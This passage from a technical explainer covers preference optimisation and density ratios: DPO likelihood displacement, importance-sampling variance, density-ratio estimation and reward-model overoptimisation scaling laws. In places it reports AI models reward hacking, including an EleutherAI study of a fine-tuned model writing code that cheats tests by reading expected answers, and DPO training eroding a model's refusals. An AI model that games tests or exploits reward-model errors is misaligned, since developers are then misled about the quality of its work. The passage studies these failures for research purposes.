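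They first tested HyPO on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging the summaries.

| Model and method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

KL divergence clearly fell, but the gain in win rate for the smaller model is less certain because results varied by about 2.5 points between training runs. In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B, HyPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still did worse than PPO at summarisation. Song and colleagues suggest this may be because separate reward models generalise better.

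### When preferred responses lose probability

DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely, with the rejected one falling further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log probability of preferred responses falls while the loss improves.

One experiment used DPO to train models on a single prompt at a time. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training favoured one single-token answer over another. When OLMo-1B was trained to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to favour "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".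 These figures are averages over ten prompts.

The cause lies in how a model scores tokens. Each token's score is the dot product of its own vector with a vector the model computes from the text so far. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (2.2, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes", where the first number measures disagreement. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.2, 1). A step in that direction changes the scores in proportion to −0.4 for "No", −1.44 for "Never" and +0.4 for "Yes". The model now favours "No" over "Never" more strongly, as intended, but only the score for "Yes" rises. "Never" expresses slightly more disagreement than "No", so moving away from it also moves the text's vector toward agreement.

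For longer responses, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal vectors to score how similar the two responses in a pair are. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, and the preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher similarity scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs of responses sampled from the model itself. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on new prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the loss penalised one refusal to favour another. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar prevented the drop and made refusals more common. Adding a loss term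 that trains the model to imitate preferred responses also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. Sampling training responses from the reference policy, as this experiment did, is therefore not enough to prevent displacement.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, describe the problem in terms of gradients. One part of each update raises the probability of the preferred response, and the other lowers the probability of the rejected one. If the two responses' gradients point in similar directions, the second part also pushes down the probability of the preferred response. DPO gives both parts equal weight. Suppose the gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the preferred one's. The preferred response keeps its probability only if the first part has at least 1.6 times the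 weight of the second, so under DPO both responses become less likely. Above 2.5 times, both become more likely.

Density-ratio losses such as DDRO and DIL set the two weights separately. Chen and colleagues observed that preferred responses lose probability less often with these losses. They also proposed reward calibration, which adjusts the weights during training and can be added to other losses. It improved benchmark results in several settings.

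Keeping the preferred response's probability from falling isn't always right, however, because the dataset may contain only mediocre responses from which the network can generalise to a better one. In an example from Song and colleagues, the reward depends on two features, and three responses have feature values of (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Labellers compare only the first two. The printed feature weights, 10 and 1, would make the third response the worst, which contradicts the paper's argument. Swapping the weights gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparisons of the first two responses show that the second feature matters more, so a model built on these features will correctly favour the third response. If all three responses start with equal probability, tuning at β = 1 raises the third to 99% and cuts the second from 33% to 1%, even though labellers preferred the second in most pairs.

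In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 100 responses and 16 shared features, DPO and online reinforcement learning both found the best response, although no comparison included it. When they removed the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

### How well the implicit reward judges new responses

The accuracy of DPO's implicit reward on unfamiliar responses matters because developers can use log density ratios to label new data, as in Dr. SoW.

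Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained DPO models and separate reward models on the same comparisons. On new examples from the training dataset, the separate reward model was more accurate than the DPO model's implicit reward in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, it was more accurate over 90% of the time. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower in the worst case.

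A gap of three points is modest, but it may matter more when the scores guide training. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from a separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

There is no obvious reason for a separate reward model to do better, since developers usually build it from the same network and train it on the same data. A later paper, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proves that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimal policies, whatever the dataset covers, if the policy and the reward model can represent the same rewards and the network can represent the best-fitting policies. For example, in the simple case shown in the table at the start of this section, a separate reward table would also leave D's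 score at its starting value, and the optimal policy for those rewards would again give D a ratio of 1.26. Song and colleagues found a difference in coverage partly because they assumed a limit on the reward model's outputs but not on DPO's log ratios.

In practice, the two approaches still perform differently. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used the DPO loss for both, with the same settings and human comparisons. For the online version, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and DPO training then used the summaries that a reward model ranked highest and lowest. The online version's win rate against human-written summaries was 56.1%, compared with 49.7% for ordinary DPO and 52.2% for two passes of DPO. The paper attributes the gap to judging a summary being simpler than writing one, so that a reward model needs less data than a policy does. Consistent with this, the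 online advantage shrank to 1.3 points for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argues that a gap in difficulty between writing and judging responses may explain why the final language models differ in quality, but not why the implicit reward generalises worse.

### Whether tuning can go beyond the base model

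The softmax gives every string some probability, so reweighting can in principle make any response common. The practical question is whether tuned models solve problems that the base model wouldn't solve in any realistic number of attempts. The evidence comes from tasks such as mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can confirm that a rare solution is correct, and not from human preferences. A learned reward model may be wrong about an unusual response.

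Researchers usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, while the tuned model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The tuned model's pass@1 is 45%, compared with 6% for the base model, but its pass@256 is only 50%, compared with almost 100%.

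Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in many models (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). The table shows their results for the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 821 held-out competition problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

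The untuned model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition at least once, and a tuned version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses could inflate the untuned model's results, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning.

But their claim that the untuned model always overtakes the tuned one is too strong. In a comparison of six algorithms, three slightly exceeded the untuned model's pass@256 on the competition problems, and all six did so on an easier benchmark. The decline is clearest after longer training. A small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) didn't prevent it and gave a much lower pass@128 than GRPO without a penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues had better results with a coefficient 100 times as large, but on a different task.

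Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only after the model has produced one. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training samples 8 responses each time the problem comes up, only 0.8% of those groups of 8 will contain a correct solution. The model therefore has to improve on such problems mainly by generalising from other problems, which can also make rare solutions rarer.

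The main evidence on the other side comes from ProRL, a method for much longer training runs. It penalises KL divergence but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current model, so the model can keep moving further from its starting point. According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL's developers argue that base models match the tuned models only in areas where they were already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add substantial ability elsewhere.

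Wu and colleagues tested this by giving ProRL models and their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model up to 16,384 attempts per problem. On a graph-colouring task, training raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, which supports the developers' argument. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for the ProRL model.

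Across all the benchmarks, a later ProRL model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average still has a 37% chance of failing all 8,192. But chance alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses. ProRL therefore extended the model's effective support on some problems but reduced it on more.

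Training on solutions from another source expands the range of problems a model can solve more reliably than reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on written reasoning from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines outside solutions with reinforcement learning. It uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the model's limit, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Because the teacher supplies solutions that the model would rarely have sampled, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have found them alone. Yue and colleagues leave open whether it could with much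 larger training runs.

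## Why ratio estimates become unstable far from the base model

Rare responses make estimates unstable even when the sample includes them. Suppose developers have paid people to rate 1,000 responses from the reference policy and want to predict a tuned model's average rating without buying new ratings. They can multiply each rating by the response's density ratio and average the results. This is importance sampling, which uses the same kind of weights as the correction for covariate shift. The estimate is right on average, but when the tuned model is far from the reference policy, it depends mostly on a few responses with huge ratios.

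### The variance of a weighted average

Let f(y) be the rating of response y. With N independent samples from the reference policy, the estimate is

(1/N) × [w(y₁) f(y₁) + … + w(y_N) f(y_N)].

It is correct on average because π_ref(y) × w(y) = π(y), so averaging w × f over the reference policy's responses gives the average of f over the tuned model's responses. The variance of the estimate is the variance of a single term divided by N:

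(1/N) × (E_ref[w² f²] − (E_π[f])²).

If every rating is 1, the bracket equals E_ref[w²] − 1, which is the chi-squared divergence. If ratings lie between −1 and 1, the bracket is at most E_ref[w²]. The average squared ratio therefore determines how large the error can be. Software often divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. For that version, Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues prove in *Importance Sampling* (2015) that the average squared error is at most 4 × E_ref[w²] / N for ratings in the same range.

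The table gives the average squared ratio for the four responses A to D.

| β | Average squared ratio | Share of it due to D | What 1,000 reference samples are worth | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 27% | 430 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 97% | 14 | 7.7 |
| 0.25 | 933 | over 99.9% | 1 | 730 |

The fourth column is the effective sample size, the number of samples from the tuned model that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual approximation is N / E_ref[w²]. When only the sampled weights are available, software computes it as (Σw)² / Σw².

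Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, found several weak steps in the derivation of the effective sample size. The approximation drops f, the function being averaged, although the same weights can work well for estimating one quantity and be useless for another. At β = 1, for instance, 1,000 reference samples are equivalent to about 430 samples from the tuned model for estimating a typical quantity, but only about 40 for estimating how often the tuned model gives D. The computed effective sample size also never falls below 1, however bad the estimate is, so it can't reveal an infinite variance.

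### Growth with length

Suppose a base model chooses each token from two equally likely options, and tuning shifts every choice by five percentage points, to 55% and 45%. The token ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and their average square is 0.5 × 1.21 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 1.01. If the choices are independent, the average squared ratio of a whole response is the product of these averages, which is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, for 500 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. A thousand 500-token samples from the base model would then be worth about 1,000/145, or seven, samples from the tuned model.

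Chen and colleagues describe the same exponential growth in their survey of trajectory ratios, and note that it also occurs in some processes whose steps depend on one another. But length alone doesn't cause the growth. Agapiou and colleagues stress that extra dimensions matter little if the two distributions hardly differ in them. If tuning changed only the first 20 tokens of a response, the average squared ratio would be 1.22 at any length.

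### The exp(KL) rule

The variance can exaggerate how many samples an estimate needs, because very rare, very large weights can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the necessary number is often close to exp(KL), where KL is the divergence of the tuned model from the reference policy. With N = exp(KL + t) samples, the average absolute error is at most

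‖f‖ × (exp(−t/4) + 2 √P(log w > KL + t/2)),

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square rating and the probability P is over the tuned model's responses. With exp(KL − t) samples, a matching bound shows that even the simplest estimate, the average weight, will probably fall well short of its true value of 1. Both bounds are useful only if the log density ratios of the tuned model's responses cluster around their average, which is the KL divergence.

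Chatterjee and Diaconis compare the distribution of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin with the distribution for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The exp(KL) rule requires about 3,700 samples, while a rule based on the variance requires about 2.8 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the gap to the fact that KL averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the effect of the rare large ones. The mean squared error can be infinite while the KL divergence is finite. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) adds that the average absolute error may still be moderate in such cases.

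The clustering condition often fails at moderate lengths. In the 500-token example, the KL divergence is 2.5, so the rule gives 12 samples. But the standard deviation of the log ratio is 2.2, and an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the required number by about nine. KL grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length. The rule therefore becomes more accurate, in relative terms, as responses get longer, but the required number of samples becomes impractically large. For the smaller of Song and colleagues' DPO summarisers, with a KL divergence of 45, the rule gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ samples.

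The rule also fails for the four responses at β = 0.5, where it gives about eight samples. D makes up 27% of the tuned model's responses, but eight reference samples would almost certainly not include it. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that avoids this problem. For a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the relative error goes to zero if and only if the number of samples becomes large compared with the density ratio of almost every relevant target response. D's ratio is 266, so by this standard a reliable estimate needs thousands of samples.

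### Samples that miss the important responses

At β = 0.25, D makes up 97% of the tuned model's responses, but 1,000 reference samples have a 37% chance of missing it. If they do, and A, B and C appear in their usual proportions, the average weight is 0.034 when it should be 1. The estimated standard deviation of that average is only 0.003, so the estimate looks precise. If the software divides by the sum of the weights, it estimates that C makes up about 95% of the tuned model's responses, when the true figure is 3.2%.

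The effective sample size computed from these weights is about 110, because the hundred or so samples of C all have the same weight. If D had appeared once, it would have been about 1. The effective sample size is therefore about a hundred times higher when D is missing, even though the estimate is worse.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this failure. Suppose we stop sampling once the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. The test will probably pass by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, even though an accurate estimate can require an arbitrarily large sample. Their bound on when the test passes is about 10³⁰³ samples for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is mainly conceptual. The coin example shows the problem at ordinary sample sizes, since the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples and was a misleading measure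 of the real error.

They suggest instead checking the largest single weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples. A share below about 1% suggests that the estimate has converged. But they give a counterexample with the same structure as D, in which one rare outcome has half of the target's probability and the check passes before that outcome has been sampled.

Developers who have the tuned model can sample from it and will notice D immediately, but they won't know how good D is, because people rated only the reference policy's responses.

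### Classifiers that separate the data but get the ratio wrong

So far the ratios were exact. When developers have to learn a ratio from two sets of samples, a large distance between the distributions causes another problem. A classifier can tell the two sets apart almost perfectly while its estimate of the ratio is far off. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this problem the density chasm.

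Suppose a response has a true log ratio of 20, so it is about 500 million times as likely under the first distribution. The logistic loss on a sample of it from the first distribution is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A classifier that put the log ratio at 10 would have a loss of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Its ratio would be too low by a factor of 22,000, but the loss is already so small that training would barely correct the error. An estimate that is too high is also hard to detect, because the evidence against it would be similar responses sampled from the second distribution, which are extremely rare.

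Rhodes and colleagues demonstrated this with two bell curves centred on zero, one a million times as wide as the other. Their classifier had a single adjustable number and could represent the true ratio exactly. With 10,000 samples, the best-fitting value was still far from the true one. They found it by searching over the possible values, so neither the model nor the optimiser caused the error. Increasing the number of samples exponentially reduced the error only linearly. They report that the problem appears when the KL divergence exceeds about 20, but the divergence in this example is only about 13, so the threshold can't be sharp.

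When both responses in a preference pair come from the reference policy, any given response is at most twice as likely among the preferred responses as under the reference policy, so the ratio is easy to learn. The two distributions are more likely to be far apart when good examples come from people or a stronger model and bad ones come from the reference policy. A classifier could then separate them by a stock phrase or a formatting habit, with little need to learn which responses are better.

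### Training losses that fall without limit

The train-loss hacking that Kato and Teshima describe can occur even when the true ratio is small. With the least-squares loss, for example, a network that has memorised both sets can output 0 for every denominator sample and 1,000 for every numerator sample, which gives a loss of −1,000. With unlimited data, denominator samples would also fall where the network outputs 1,000, and the squared term in the loss would penalise those outputs. Memorising is easy with long texts because two samples are almost never identical.

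In one test, Kato and Teshima drew 1,000 samples from each of two bell-curve distributions whose centres differed in one dimension. As they raised the number of dimensions from 10 to 50, the squared error of an ordinary neural network rose from 1.3 to 8.7, although the extra dimensions contained no information about the ratio. A less flexible kernel method had an error of 1.8 in 50 dimensions.

Capping the network's output doesn't solve the problem, because the network can still output zero on one set and the cap on the other. In an image experiment where the true ratio was at most 2, a network capped at 3 still performed poorly. If the true ratio has a known upper bound, one part of the loss can't be negative with unlimited data, so Kato and Teshima replace the sample average of that part with zero whenever it falls below zero. This correction introduces some bias, which shrinks quickly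 as the data grow. At the best setting, it reduced the error in 50 dimensions to 1.6.

### Clipping and bounded ratios

Clipping lowers every weight above a chosen cap to the cap. With a cap of 10 at β = 0.5, the average squared ratio falls from 73 to 2.6, but D's weight falls from 266 to 10. After rescaling, D's estimated share of the tuned model's responses is 1.3%, compared with a true share of 27%. If D is a response that exploits the reward model, the clipped estimate misses most of the exploitation.

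Raising the cap as the sample grows reduces this bias. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for long-run averages, such estimates can converge even when the average squared ratio is infinite, though more slowly than usual. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) instead replaces the largest weights with values from a smooth curve fitted to them, and reports more accurate error estimates than with plain or clipped weights. Neither method can recover a response missing from the sample. GRPO's clipping differs because it applies only to the ratio between the current policy and the sampling policy.

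A bounded ratio, like the one RDRO uses, divides by a mixture of the tuned model and the reference policy. If the mixture is 10% tuned model and 90% reference policy, the ratio for D at β = 0.5 is 9.67, just below the limit of 10. The bounded ratio is easier to estimate, but as Chen and colleagues point out, it is a different quantity. Converting it back to the original ratio makes the estimate unstable again. A bounded estimate that is 1% too high gives a density ratio of 382 instead of 266, and one that is 1% too low gives 203. RDRO avoids this conversion by assuming that the reference policy is already such a mixture.

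### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues' own remedy is to split a large ratio into a chain of smaller ones:

p₀/p₃ = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × (p₂/p₃).

Telescoping creates samples from intermediate distributions by blending samples from the two distributions being compared, then trains a classifier for each neighbouring pair. Neighbours are hard to tell apart, so each classifier has to learn its ratio accurately. On the bell-curve problem, telescoping did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. On a problem with 320 variables, it accurately estimated a KL divergence of 80, while single classifiers became severely inaccurate above 20.

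A chain of ratios requires more models and gives errors more places to enter. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) notes that model size grows linearly with the number of steps. Errors in the same direction also multiply, so ten ratios that are each 10% too high give a product about 2.6 times the true value. Text is also awkward to blend. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues take some parts from one sample and the rest from another, which would turn two coherent answers into one that changes subject halfway through. A classifier could easily tell such a text from a real answer, so a large gap between distributions might remain at each end of the chain.

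A subtler problem is that each classifier trains on samples from its own part of the chain, but the final product requires all of them to be accurate for the same response. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this harmful in their experiments, and suggest that sharing parameters between the classifiers helped. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) instead trains one multi-class classifier on all the distributions. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) adds training samples from the distribution on which the ratio will be used, which can reduce the error.

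Amalanshu and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method unless further assumptions are made. Suppose a method computes a confidence interval for the average, over a third distribution, of the log ratio between two others, and must be 99% reliable whatever the third distribution is. At least 92% of the time, the interval will be no narrower than the sum of the third distribution's KL divergences from the other two, minus 2 log N, where N is the number of samples. If the sum is 100, a million samples only reduce this minimum width to about 72.

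### Repeated rounds of tuning

Tuning a model in several rounds, with fresh responses and labels each time, resembles telescoping. In the example, a first round at β = 1 gives the policy in the table's first row. A second round at β = 1 uses that policy as the reference and multiplies by exp(r) again, which gives exactly the β = 0.5 policy. A third round at β = 0.5 gives the β = 0.25 policy. The average squared ratios of the three steps are 2.3, 3.7 and 3.5, compared with 933 for a single step. With 1,000 new samples per round, the effective sample sizes are about 430, 270 and 280. D also becomes easy to study, since it appears about once in the first batch, 25 times in the second and 266 times in the third.

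But telescoping starts with samples from both ends of the chain, and its target is fixed. In repeated tuning, we have no samples from the final policy, and each round's result determines which responses the next round uses. If the first batch doesn't include D, the first round may not make D any more common. Errors also accumulate differently because we don't need to multiply estimates together. We can always compute the latest model's exact density ratio to the original reference policy from the two sets of weights, but we don't know whether people would want the model to have that ratio.

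Fresh labels are therefore as important as fresh samples. If D's reward of 4 is a mistake, three rounds with the same reward model would reach the same bad policy as one large step. But if people label the second batch, they see about 25 examples of D and can correct the reward before D becomes the most common response.

### Estimating the rate of rare exploits

EleutherAI, a research organisation, tried to use importance sampling as an early warning of reward hacking. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model, on programming solutions that cheat flawed tests. The researchers then asked how often the model would cheat in ways it had not trained on, such as writing a program that reads the expected answer from the test's memory. Early in training, such exploits were so rare that measuring them by ordinary sampling would have taken too many samples.

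To find exploits faster, the researchers trained a second copy of the model, the donor, to cheat more often. They took the opening words of the donor's reasoning and let the original model continue from there. They weighted each successful exploit by the probability of those opening words under the original model divided by their probability under the donor. For comparison, they measured the real exploit rate using up to 64 ordinary attempts per problem.

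| Training checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The first estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate at that checkpoint comes from only two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but chance can't explain an error that large. The estimates then fluctuated because each early estimate depended on only one to ten successful exploits with very unequal weights. By the time the estimates were within a factor of six of the measured rate, exploits were common enough to find by ordinary sampling. Some later estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability but can happen when the weights don't have to sum to one.

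The early estimates were too low because the donor's reasoning was about cheating, while most early exploits came from innocent reasoning that still led to cheating code. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the measured exploits followed reasoning with no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, the share was 16.7%. The donor rarely produced the reasoning openings that led to most early exploits, so the samples missed them, just as a sample from the reference policy can miss D. Longer openings led to more exploits but were much less probable under the original model, which made the weights more uneven.

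The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Its slope over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that later exceeded a 10% rate from those that did not. But this was an easy test with 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. The researchers also used supervised training, so they don't know whether the trend would give the same warning in a real reinforcement learning run.

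## Why errors in the ratio become overoptimisation

Suppose D, the rare response with the highest proxy reward, is actually bad. The true rewards of A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 2 and 0, so the reward model is right about the first three and overrates D by four points. The reweighting formula puts the reward in an exponent, so this error multiplies D's odds against every other response by exp(4/β). This factor is about 55 when β = 1, about 3,000 when β = 0.5 and almost 9 million when β = 0.25.

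| | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy reward | 0.50 | 1.13 | 2.23 | 3.93 |
| Average true reward | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| Probability of D | 0.1% | 2.5% | 26.6% | 96.6% |

The true reward peaks at about 1.24 when β is near 0.6, and then collapses while the proxy reward keeps rising.

Testing the reward model on the reference policy's responses would give little warning of overoptimisation, because its scores there have a correlation of 0.98 with the true rewards and are only 0.004 too high on average. Among the responses of the policy tuned at β = 0.5, the correlation is −0.44. Differentiating the reweighting formula shows that, as 1/β increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the scores and the true rewards among the tuned policy's current responses. Further tuning therefore raises the average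 true reward while this covariance is positive and lowers it once the covariance turns negative.

Milder errors also make high-scoring responses worse than their scores suggest, because a high score partly reflects overestimation. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a response that scores two points above the mean is, on average, only one point above the mean in quality. More optimisation still improves true reward in this case, but by less than the proxy reward suggests. For true reward to fall, the errors have to be worse among high-scoring responses than this simple model allows, as they are with D. Heavy-tailed errors, in which huge overestimates are rare but more common than under a normal distribution, can also make true reward fall.

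### Measuring overoptimisation with a known judge

Plotting true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements by replacing the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

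The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let a and b be constants fitted to the data. The curves were close to

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the initial model's quality at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to the initial quality at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They had no theoretical derivation for either formula, and the second is wrong close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

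Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted reward models of every size, while b fell smoothly as they grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. If a/b rose from 2 to 3, for example, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 55. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a smaller policy and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

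Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method can be too large or needlessly small for another. This is unsurprising because a model can change its wording without affecting the reward, and these changes still add to the divergence.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score at that divergence was no better. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as stopping early would have done. The reweighting view accounts for the higher proxy score, because the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward of all policies at a given KL divergence. It reaches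 that reward by using the reward model's errors as efficiently as the accurate parts of its scores. The researchers warn that the finding may be sensitive to the training settings, and they tested it with only one size of policy and one size of reward model.

Their formula also gives a rough estimate of the gain from collecting fresh labels. Developers could cover the distance d in k equal rounds, training a new reward model before each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is b × d × log k higher than after a single round. The gain comes entirely from the b term, which makes the curve bend. The ordinary shortfall from selecting on noise, which Gao and colleagues associate with a, remains.

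The gold model is a limited stand-in for people. It shares an architecture with the proxies, so its errors may be similar to theirs. The experiments also can't capture cases where labellers themselves reward the wrong thing.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO uses an implicit reward, β log w, instead of a separate reward model, and this reward can be wrong in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tuned Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO applies a squared loss to the same gap in log ratios as DPO, and SLiC applies a hinge loss to it. The researchers ran each method with seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

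Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, most models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved furthest from the reference policy and got worse almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, was more robust, especially with IPO. The curve from reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results support the general shape more than the particular formula.

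The usual training statistics were poor predictors of overoptimisation. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate. A fall in the probability of the preferred responses was not a reliable sign either, because win rates improved during the first part of that fall and dropped only later. Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length, the best-known exploit. The correction changed which KL divergences gave good results, but it did not prevent the decline in win rates.

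One explanation for the decline is that DPO lacks control over responses that no one has compared. It can therefore assign a high density ratio to a response without good evidence that people prefer it, as can reinforcement learning with a mistaken reward model.

### Later measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer and larger models and focused on the amount of preference data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model judged up to 300,000 pairs, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from its choices. For each of 128 test prompts, the researchers sampled 8,192 responses from the reference policy, then applied either best-of-n or the exponential reweighting formula itself to those samples. This removes the training algorithm as a possible cause, so any overoptimisation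 comes from the reward model and the target distribution.

The highest gold score that each proxy could achieve grew very slowly, roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, and Aouad and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the two fits. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted better when the labels were noiseless. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every case.

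Their theory treats tuning as picking one response from many whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. No method can then gain more than

s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence from the reference policy and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A larger K stops helping once it passes the logarithmic term, so the amount of KL divergence worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the data. Real responses are not independent, since learning that one clear explanation is good tells us something about others, and reward models exist to exploit that. It is a little surprising that the prediction fits as well as it does.

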